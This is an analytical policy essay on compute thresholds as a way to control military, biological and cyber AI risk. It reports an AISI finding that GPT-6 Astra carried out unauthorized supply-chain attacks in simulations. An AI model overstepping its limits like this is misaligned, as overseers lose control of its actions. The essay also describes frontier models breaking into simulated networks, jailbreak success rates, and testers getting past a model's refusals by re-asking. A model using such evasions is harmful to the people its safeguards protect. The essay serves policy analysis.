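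Companies seeking licenses to export new chips would provide access to them for testing, and owners of large datasets would supply samples. Researchers would run the tests in a secure government computing facility, using standards from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body. If the researchers used mid-range chips to automate the discovery of software vulnerabilities, for example, the Commerce Department would have to update its export limits.

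Testing how much computing power each military task needs would tie the thresholds to evidence, but a government must also be able to control the hardware, as with the supercomputers of the 1990s. Tests of drone target recognition would show that the task needs only a cheap, widely available chip. Russian drones have contained Jetson processors, which suggests that a limit covering such chips would be difficult to enforce. A government might conclude from the tests that no chip limit is worth having for drones.

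Training data could be a better indicator of military purpose than compute. Brockmann points out that arms producers often collect and label their own data, which makes its purpose easier to determine. For example, training images with boxes drawn around a destroyer's radars reveal more about a model's purpose than the amount of compute used to train it.

### Present uses and future catastrophes

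In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that governments have neglected the surveillance and targeting systems that armies already use because they have focused on whether AI might help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their examples are Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. These systems make error-prone predictions from personal data, and Khlaaf and colleagues hold that the systems have contributed to a large civilian death toll. None of the three is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose model that the 10^26 threshold in Biden's executive order was designed for.

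Khlaaf and colleagues also worry that foundation models will make such targeting easier. Developers train these models on huge amounts of information about real people, and an adversary could use the models to identify and track those people. Khlaaf and colleagues recommend keeping personal data out of commercial models and possibly separating those models from military AI. These measures would not have prevented the harm they attribute to Lavender, which isn't a foundation model, but could matter more as armies adopt foundation models.

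It is hard to prove that attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. A government can require reports on the largest models and regulate face recognition separately. The stronger point in *Mind the Gap* is that neither strategic denial nor risk reduction addresses some harms. Denial is aimed at a rival's targeting systems, and risk reduction at catastrophes. If a government or its ally uses an unreliable system to select targets, civilians may die, but neither aim gives officials a reason to intervene, and lowering the compute threshold would not give them one.

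### What large models and large numbers of chips add

The argument that militarily useful AI needs only modest computing power relies heavily on tasks such as recognizing vehicles and faces. Planning a campaign, simulating an opponent's decisions or drawing conclusions from thousands of intelligence reports requires broader knowledge and more reasoning, and the best general-purpose models may have a large advantage at these tasks. Chinese military researchers' interest in DeepSeek so soon after ChatBIT suggests that they want stronger models when they can get them. But, as with supercomputers, they may want more capability than they need.

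Ukraine's experience does not settle whether militarily useful AI needs large amounts of computing power. The Griselda system transcribes and analyzes intercepted Russian communications, and its founder told CSIS that it reduces the human labor required by 99 percent. Delta, the software that shows Ukrainian units where the enemy is and helps them coordinate their drones, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that such coordinating software will matter more than the drones themselves and will eventually choose targets and weapons across an entire force. That might require frontier models, but much of Delta's value so far has come from connecting many different sensors and drones to one system.

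A stronger argument for chip controls is that they limit how many copies of a model a rival can run. A government that wanted to analyze video from a million cameras at 30 frames per second, using a model the size of YOLOv8-large, would need about 5 trillion operations per second for each camera. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak speed could handle about 80 cameras, so the government would need about 12,500 H100s, even though a single chip could train the model.

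The Ukrainian defense ministry's software for analyzing recorded drone footage uses so much computing power that the ministry reserves it for the most difficult cases, such as low-resolution or high-altitude video.

A government could, however, reduce the requirement to about 420 H100s by analyzing one frame per second, and inexpensive processors inside the cameras could do some of the analysis. Drones already carry their own processors. Putting AI guidance on half of Ukraine's drones would take about a million small modules, which a limit on powerful data-center chips would not affect.

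Limiting how many copies of a model a rival can run is most useful against large models that run in data centers. It requires a cap on the rival's aggregate total processing performance (TPP), because a limit on training compute cannot stop the rival from running a model it has already downloaded, such as DeepSeek or Llama. Limiting copies mainly helps with strategic denial. It does less to prevent catastrophe, because even a few copies of a model that helps people make biological weapons could be enough to cause one.

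Small models can also depend on large ones, and their own training compute then understates the total compute needed to create them. ChatBIT needed little additional training because Meta had already trained the model it was built on. Developers can train a small model on a large model's answers, a method called distillation, or have a large model label pictures that people would otherwise label by hand. Restricting access to the best large models could therefore delay some small military models.

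How long the delay lasts depends on what other developers publish. The Chinese researchers behind ChatBIT did not need the chips to train Llama because they could download it. Chip controls do not stop such downloads, and according to SIPRI, export controls on software generally exempt anything in the public domain. Khlaaf and colleagues add that an adversary can imitate even an unpublished model by sending it questions and training another model on the answers.

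## Biological and chemical design models below the frontier

Most models that design chemicals, proteins and genomes are far below the frontier, and some of their designs could be dangerous. Small models could therefore contribute to a catastrophe, so they matter for risk reduction as well as for strategic denial, which their success in Ukraine makes harder.

The best-known warning, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022) by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, describes an exercise at a company that uses AI to look for new medicines. For a conference on chemical and biological threats, they had a drug-discovery model search for toxic molecules. In under six hours on the company's own server, the model proposed about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including some known chemical warfare agents.

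The researchers did not make or test any of these molecules, so nobody knows how many are as toxic as predicted or how many a chemist could produce. A weapon also requires a way to store and deliver the chemical. Anyone who had solved those problems could use a known agent, so a list of new ones adds less danger than one might expect from the number 40,000.

The study is stronger evidence about computing power. An A100 at peak speed performs about 7 x 10^18 operations in six hours, less than a ten-millionth of 10^26. That figure excludes the model's original training, but a small company had been able to afford it.

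### How large biological models are

Many biological models learn from sequences much as language models learn from text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, so a model can learn from either by predicting a missing part of the chain or the next one.

Biohub's *ESM3*, the announcement of a protein model of that name, gives its size as 98 billion parameters and its training compute as more than 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2, a DNA model, has 40 billion parameters in its larger version. Brixi and colleagues (2026), in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, report training it on 9 trillion base pairs, which gives

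C = 6 x (40 x 10^9) x (9 x 10^12) = about 2.2 x 10^24 FLOP.

The formula is approximate for Evo 2, because its internal design differs from that of most language models. But Asimov Press, in *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, also puts Evo 2's training compute at about twice that of ESM3. Compared with Evo 2, DeepSeek-V3, a general language model, took about 1.5 times as much compute, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 46 times as much.

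Most biological models are much smaller. For *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, the research group Epoch AI collected 1,196 models, nearly all released since September 2024. It could find training compute for only a few, ranging from 10^17 FLOP, which an H100 at peak speed can perform in under two minutes, to 10^24 FLOP. Universities built most of the models. Only 3.2 percent of the models, and 1.4 percent of those that weren't frontier language models, had any documented safeguard against misuse.

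Few of these models have an obvious connection to weapons. To find those that might have one, the research organization RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, assessed 57 of the most advanced biological tools. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 red, meaning high concern, and 15 amber, meaning that each case needs further assessment. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source.

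A red rating is a judgment about possible misuse, not evidence that anyone has made a pathogen with the tool. In 2025 the National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that no available AI tool could design a new, working virus from scratch. The main obstacle was a lack of data linking a virus's genetic sequence to its ability to replicate, spread and cause disease. Later that year, Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models* that they had used Evo models to design working viruses. Those viruses infect only bacteria, and the team used a known virus as a template, but the result makes the Academies' conclusion look less secure.

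### A lower threshold for biology

One answer is to give biological models their own, lower threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data," a thousandth of its general threshold. The following table applies that definition to several models.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Training data | Covered at 10^23? |
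|---|---|---|---|
| Urbina and colleagues' drug-discovery model | no estimate | small molecules | no |
| ESM-2 | below 10^23 | proteins | no |
| Galactica | above 10^23 | scientific text and some biological data | disputed |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 x 10^23 | proteins | yes |
| ESM3 | above 10^24 | proteins | yes |
| Evo 2 | about 2.2 x 10^24 | DNA, without viruses that infect human cells | yes |

The order did not define "primarily," so experts disagreed about whether it covered Galactica. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* treats the model as probably exempt because less than half of its training data was biological. John Halstead, in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, counts it among the three known models over the threshold.

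If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could include a great deal of biological data in a larger model's training without the lower threshold applying. Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP typically uses around 10 trillion tokens, while public databases held about 7 billion protein sequences. At 200 to 300 amino acids per sequence and one token per amino acid, those sequences would come to 1.4 to 2.1 trillion tokens. The developer could include all of them and the training data could still be mostly text.

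The wording also left out most of chemistry. A drug-discovery model trained on small molecules uses no biological sequence data, so only the general threshold of 10^26 would apply to it. Small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's survey.

Even among protein models, the threshold missed ESM-2, which was too small to be covered but has become the most common starting point for other biological models. Epoch AI counted 58 models that developers had made by fine-tuning it. Evo 2 exceeds the threshold more than twentyfold, but its developers excluded viruses that infect human cells from its training data. *The time window before biological AI spreads* notes that this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. A far smaller model trained on those viruses could be more worrying than Evo 2 and still fall below the threshold.

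Training data may be a better marker than training compute. Epoch AI's survey suggests that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biological AI more than computing power does. A rule on sensitive data could also be narrow, since viral proteins make up only about 2 percent of UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases. In August 2026, a RAND report recommended protecting both biological tools and datasets, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026).

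Data rules have weaknesses too. Much of the data is already public, so restrictions would work best on data that scientists have yet to produce. Outsiders cannot easily evaluate a model trained on a secret dataset. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can fine-tune it on the material the developer left out. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* raises the more basic problem that a model might learn some of what it needs about dangerous viruses from harmless organisms, because living things share ancestors. Nobody yet knows how much a model could learn this way.

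### The case for and against domain-specific thresholds

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models but are undecided about using them for biology. In any domain, they require that risk rise somewhat regularly with training compute and that the threshold cover few enough developers to be practical.

Specialized tools such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, do badly on both tests. Researchers have not established how the capabilities of such tools grow with compute, and data quality matters much more for them than for general-purpose models. They also need roughly a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would apply to many laboratories.

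Heim and Koessler see a better case for applying compute thresholds to models such as ESM3, which resemble language models and can do many biological tasks. The evidence that scale improves biological models is mixed. xTrimoPGLM-100B was trained with more compute than ESM-2 and outperformed it on most tests, and Epoch AI wrote in an earlier analysis that protein language models had benefited greatly from scale. However, *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* describes the effect of scale on biological models as modest or inconsistent.

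A threshold could still be worth having if it only required a report. When Halstead wrote, the 10^23 threshold covered at most three known models, so it put very little burden on the field, and it gave officials a chance to learn about the largest models before other developers built on them. The burden would grow as more laboratories crossed the threshold.

The more serious difficulty is that, once the report arrives, a regulator may have no safe way to finish examining the model. Heim and Koessler would use tests of the model's capabilities to decide which safeguards it needs. Testers can check whether a language model gives a novice dangerous information that experts already have. Halstead points out that for a biological design tool, they might have to find out whether a new design works, which could mean creating a dangerous virus.

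Halstead recommends that governments start by reviewing published research for signs of dangerous capabilities. He would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers' orders. Such screening resembles an end-use control because it applies when someone tries to turn a design into a physical object, however small the model that produced the design. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) reports that the United States has its first serious bipartisan bill to make screening mandatory. Screening would have to improve along with the design tools, which may eventually produce sequences unlike those of any known pathogen.

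### General models as advisers

General-purpose language models pose a different danger. They might help someone with little training do work that now requires an expert. High training compute is a more plausible warning sign of this danger, because the models that give the best scientific advice tend to be among the largest.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much advice from language models helps novices in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks representing the steps needed to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a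 harmless virus.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent), though chance could explain the gap. The AI group struggled to assemble DNA, partly because the models often gave them incorrect sequences and the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

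The trial was too small to show that the models were useless. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Combining the results from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

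The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up. But they were new to this kind of work with AI, and the models have improved since the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. By contrast, Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that existing models can already guide a motivated user toward a biological weapon. Their evidence consists of examples of what models can explain, while the trial measured what people managed to do, and the DNA task shows that the two can differ widely.

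In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. A year later, Anthropic reported in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors," but judged that the model had not crossed its higher threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its findings concern a different group from the one in the trial, since people with training are better able to notice a wrong answer and ask a useful follow-up question.

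### Whether the two aims divide by domain

General-purpose models may also reduce the expertise needed to use the small biological tools. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, found that AI agents, language models that can operate other software, could take the first steps in using such tools. The agent might be above a compute threshold while the biological tool was far below it. Safeguards on the agent could then stop a novice, but not a specialist who already knew how to run the tool.

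Small, specialized models can matter for catastrophic risk in biology, so the field does not fit a division that assigns such models to strategic denial and large, general ones to risk reduction.

A better argument for dividing the aims by domain is that governments disagree about who should have AI-guided drones, but most have joined treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, even for their own militaries. A government pursuing either aim should therefore want to keep tools for designing such weapons out of everyone's hands. The two aims still conflict in part, because the same tools help design vaccines and medicines. A government focused on denial might withhold them to slow a rival's biotechnology industry, while one focused on risk might share them under supervision.

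A compute threshold cannot follow this division. The drone models and most of the biological ones are far below 10^26 FLOP, and within biology, compute does little to distinguish a vaccine tool from a dangerous one. Where the United States has used a separate threshold for biology, it has set it at 10^23 FLOP for safety reports and 10^24 FLOP in its rules on investment in Chinese AI. xTrimoPGLM-100B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap, falls between the two.

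## Frontier models with offensive cyber capability

The strongest case for a single threshold comes from computer hacking. A model that can break into well-protected networks could help an army shut down an enemy's power grid or a criminal gang shut down a hospital. Both uses depend on the same skill, and the models best at it are large and general-purpose, unlike drone software and most biological tools, so a high compute threshold might cover them.

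Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicts repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by Russia, China or other hostile states, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*.

### Tests on simulated company networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability partly by having models attack simulated networks. One, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

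A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos succeeded six times out of ten. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on the systems that run industrial equipment.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks, measured in human working time, at which models succeed at least 80% of the time. In February 2026, it calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but AISI could not say exactly how much because it had only six tasks that would take a human eight hours or more, and both models solved nearly all of them.

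The first two simulated networks were easier to attack than many real ones because the models started with access, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI therefore spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had solved it.

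| Simulated network | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
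| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The Zero Energy result also has limits. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the network had automated protection but no security staff to respond. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, although Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that they still had no login credentials. Peter Haigh of the NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but added that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

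### How the developers classified and restricted their models

OpenAI decides which safeguards a model needs by testing what it can do. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

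In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated it Critical, making it the first model with that rating. The company based the rating on automated benchmarks and expert assessments, during which Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

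OpenAI was judging its own product, but outside results are consistent with its assessment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on hard challenges was 39 percent, up from Sol's 17 percent. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

Anthropic and OpenAI both limited access to their models. According to Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Anthropic suggested that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for public release. It announced the model alongside Project Glasswing, which ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* describes as a cybersecurity testing alliance with rival laboratories and other companies. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to offer advanced cybersecurity work only to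 a small group of testers at first. It planned to extend that access later to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies on Astra's safeguards to prevent misuse. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent succeeded, but an attacker's success rate against the whole system could differ because OpenAI also uses separate software to detect misuse.

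Unlike a compute threshold, a capability test can only be applied to an existing model, but developers can run it before the model is finished. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model even if the company doesn't plan to release it, and OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened its safeguards.

### A threshold that outsiders cannot check

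*Path to Astra* does not state how much compute OpenAI used to train Astra. AISI's April and May reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 give no training figures either. Anyone can estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute from its published parameter and training-token counts. Without those numbers for Astra and Mythos Preview, an outsider cannot check this way whether their training compute exceeds 10^26 FLOP.

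Frontier models with offensive cyber capability may well exceed the compute threshold, since they are among the most capable general-purpose models, but the threshold would still have to separate them from weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. OpenAI could have achieved that improvement with far more training compute, better methods, or both. If it came mostly from better methods, the two models could be on the same side of almost any threshold.

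The two versions of Mythos Preview present a similar problem, because the newer one completed Cooling Tower, which the older one could not. If a little further training accounts for the difference, no practical compute threshold could separate them. AISI notes that its estimates of frontier models' capabilities can change meaningfully with later versions of a model.

### How long a fixed threshold would hold

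How soon better algorithms make a fixed threshold obsolete depends on how fast they improve. If training becomes g times as efficient each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / g^t.

At a threefold yearly gain, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would need this much in three years:

10^26 / 3^3 = about 4 x 10^24 FLOP.

That is only slightly more than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. A regulator could lower the threshold to match, but it would then cover many older, less efficient models that lack the capability.

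The rate is uncertain. The nine-month doubling cited earlier equals a gain of about 2.5 times a year. The other rates in this table are assumptions, included to show how much the answer depends on the rate. The last column assumes that the first model with some dangerous capability took 5 x 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed after three years for what takes 10^26 FLOP today | Time until a new model with the dangerous capability could fall below 10^26 FLOP |
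|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.3 x 10^25 | 28 months |
| 2.5 times | 6.3 x 10^24 | 21 months |
| 3 times | 3.7 x 10^24 | 18 months |
| 5 times | 8 x 10^23 | 12 months |

A compute threshold might remain effective for one to two years or slightly longer if the first dangerous model exceeded it by a comfortable margin, but for much less time if the model only just exceeded it. The compute needed for hacking ability could also fall at a different rate from the compute needed for general language ability, on which researchers have more data.

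OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by how well its models predict text before any refinement, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197*. This measure would reflect better algorithms as well as more compute, but not later refinements, which may matter a great deal for hacking.

### The lag of open-weight models

Limits on access may stop working before the compute threshold does. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February on short hacking tasks and did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the simulated networks. AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months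 for most of 2025.

CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center, reached a similar conclusion about general ability. It judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. Users can remove the safeguards and run the model where nobody can monitor its use. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got around this by asking a few more times.

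If efficiency triples each year, a developer four to seven months behind would still need about 50 to 70 percent of the original compute. An open-weight equivalent of a model trained with 5 x 10^26 FLOP would therefore probably exceed 10^26 as well. The threshold would identify it correctly, but an American or European duty on developers would have little effect if the developer was in China and had already published the weights.

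Distillation might also help the follower catch up faster. Researchers at Graphistry, a security company, suggested that Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 on the answers of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

Open-weight models could fall further behind again. AISI warned that its result does not predict whether they will repeat the large jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If the lag of four to seven months held for GPT-6 Astra, an open-weight equivalent would appear between January and April 2027. AISI has said that comparable capabilities may appear in open-weight models that year, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

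### Compute spent while the model runs

A model's hacking ability also depends on how much computing it is allowed to use during the attack. AISI measures this in tokens, which include the text the model produces as it reasons. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest tasks every time. Without the limit, it also solved the sixth every time. On The Last Ones, models performed better with more tokens, up to AISI's limit of 100 million, and AISI expected further gains beyond that.

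A training-compute threshold does not include the compute used to run a model. A model slightly below the threshold might, with a large enough token budget, match what a model above it does with a small one. But more tokens do not always make up for a weaker model. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through The Last Ones despite the same 100-million-token limit.

A single attack takes very little compute compared with training. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so if the model used 100 billion parameters for each token, which is only an assumption, the run would have taken

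C = 2 x (100 x 10^9) x (73.1 x 10^6) = about 1.5 x 10^19 FLOP.

That is about one seven-millionth of 10^26. An H100 running at 40 percent of peak speed would do the computation for one such attack in about ten hours. Ten thousand attacks a day would require about 4,300 H100s, and probably more, because chips usually run less efficiently when a model is generating text. A cap on a rival's aggregate TPP could therefore limit a large campaign but not a handful of attacks on important targets.

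The runs are also cheap. The median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### Who should have these models

For now, strategic denial and risk reduction apply to the same models. A government with either aim has reason to keep hostile states and criminals from accessing Mythos Preview and Astra without their safeguards.

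Denial might even make risk reduction easier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only as much as their lead over China allows, so they should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. I find her objection persuasive because a government that never decides how large a lead it needs can always postpone the slowdown. The lead over published Chinese models was also only a few months by AISI's measure of hacking ability.

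The harder objection is that defenders need the same models as attackers. A company has to find the flaws in its software before someone else does, and the months before open-weight models catch up help defenders only if they can use the best closed models then. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with some legitimate security work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that they could also interrupt tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

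Allied governments are among those defenders. AISI, part of the British government, could measure Astra's capabilities only because it could test the model with its cyber safeguards switched off. A ban on sharing any model above a threshold would have prevented that test. A government that adopted a policy of denial would make exceptions for allies, as the 1990s supercomputer rules did, and for its own armed forces.

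If the goal is to reduce risk, there is less reason to exempt military users from supervision, because the model might do something its user never asked for. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra carried out unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. In OpenAI's own tests, however, Astra had never tried to attack off-limits systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of cases. This disagreement is a good reason to supervise the model's use, whether by a bank or an air force.

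Exceptions also require someone to check who the user is. Export controls on chips, or on model weights as the Biden administration proposed in January 2025, do not stop people abroad from using a model on American servers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that such users can lie about their identity and location. A developer can use a compute threshold to identify which models need these checks, but the checks are closer to an end-use control.

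The aims can also conflict over what a government should do with the results. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI began reporting them to its maintainers. Fixing such flaws reduces risk for users everywhere, including those in a rival's army, but an intelligence agency might have preferred to keep the flaws secret and use them.

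## The 10^26 line in the United States: from safety reports to export control

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered American policy in October 2023, when President Biden used it to decide which AI developers had to report to the government. In January 2025, the Commerce Department used the same threshold to decide which models companies needed a license to export. This changed the threshold's purpose, whom it bound, and the consequences of crossing it.

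### Safety reports under Executive Order 14110

Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), applied to what it called dual-use foundation models. These had at least tens of billions of parameters, were trained on broad data and could be used for a wide range of purposes. They also had to be very good, or easy to make very good, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model with safeguards, such as refusing to discuss nerve agents, could still meet the definition.

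All three dangers exist no matter who owns the model, so this is a definition for reducing risk. It does not mention drones, campaign planning or a rival's army.

A developer cannot know whether an unfinished model will meet such a definition, so the order set interim thresholds. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they had trained it mainly on biological sequences. The Commerce Department was to replace these thresholds with its own technical conditions and update them regularly. The order did not specify whether the thresholds should go up or down.

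Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how they protected both from theft. They also had to share safety test results. Until the government issued testing guidance, this meant the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

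Owners of large computing clusters had to report where they were and how powerful they were. The interim threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second in a single data center with fast networking. In H100 chips running at 16 bits, that is

10^20 / (989 x 10^12) = about 101,000 chips.

At 40 percent of its peak speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in

10^26 / (0.4 x 10^20) = 2.5 x 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

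A company could avoid reporting its cluster by using one a tenth the size, but training would take almost ten months and the company would still have to report the model. The order also did not specify a number format, so an owner counting 8-bit operations would have reached the threshold with about 51,000 chips. A threshold set in total processing performance (TPP) would have avoided this problem.

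Biden imposed these duties without new legislation under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The reporting provisions did not let the government stop a training run or block a model's release.

For foreign developers, the order relied on emergency economic powers instead. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The interim threshold was again 10^26 operations, but it applied only if the customer also used a cluster above the 10^20 threshold. The order therefore used the 10^26 line for foreign customers from the beginning.

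The reporting duty applied to companies, so a military laboratory would not have had to report a model it trained itself. A defense contractor would still have had to report its own large models. The order also excluded components of national security systems from its guidelines for safety testing.

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. His later order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents American leadership in AI as a way to promote "national and economic security and dominance across many domains." That reasoning is closer to the case for strategic denial than to the case for the reports Biden required.

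### The same number as an export control

A week before the revocation, BIS released the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS cited an intelligence assessment that AI models could "enable advanced military and intelligence applications" and "lower the barriers to entry for non-experts" to develop weapons of mass destruction. It also listed cyberattacks and mass surveillance as risks.

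This joined the two aims in one justification. When BIS first restricted AI chips in 2022, it also mentioned weapons of mass destruction, but it meant a government using computers to design and test them. By 2025 it was also worried about amateurs. Keeping chips from the Chinese military addresses China's weapons program, but an amateur could be anywhere, including the United States.

The rule required a license to export the weights of any model trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless the developer had published the weights. BIS argued that because weights are easy to copy, even one leak could be extremely dangerous, for example if it gave a terrorist organization permanent access to a model.

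BIS gave two reasons for choosing 10^26 operations. Weights of models below that level were already stored around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so a lower threshold would not work. Technical experts across the government also agreed that the next generation of models, trained with 10^26 operations, would make dangerous activities significantly easier.

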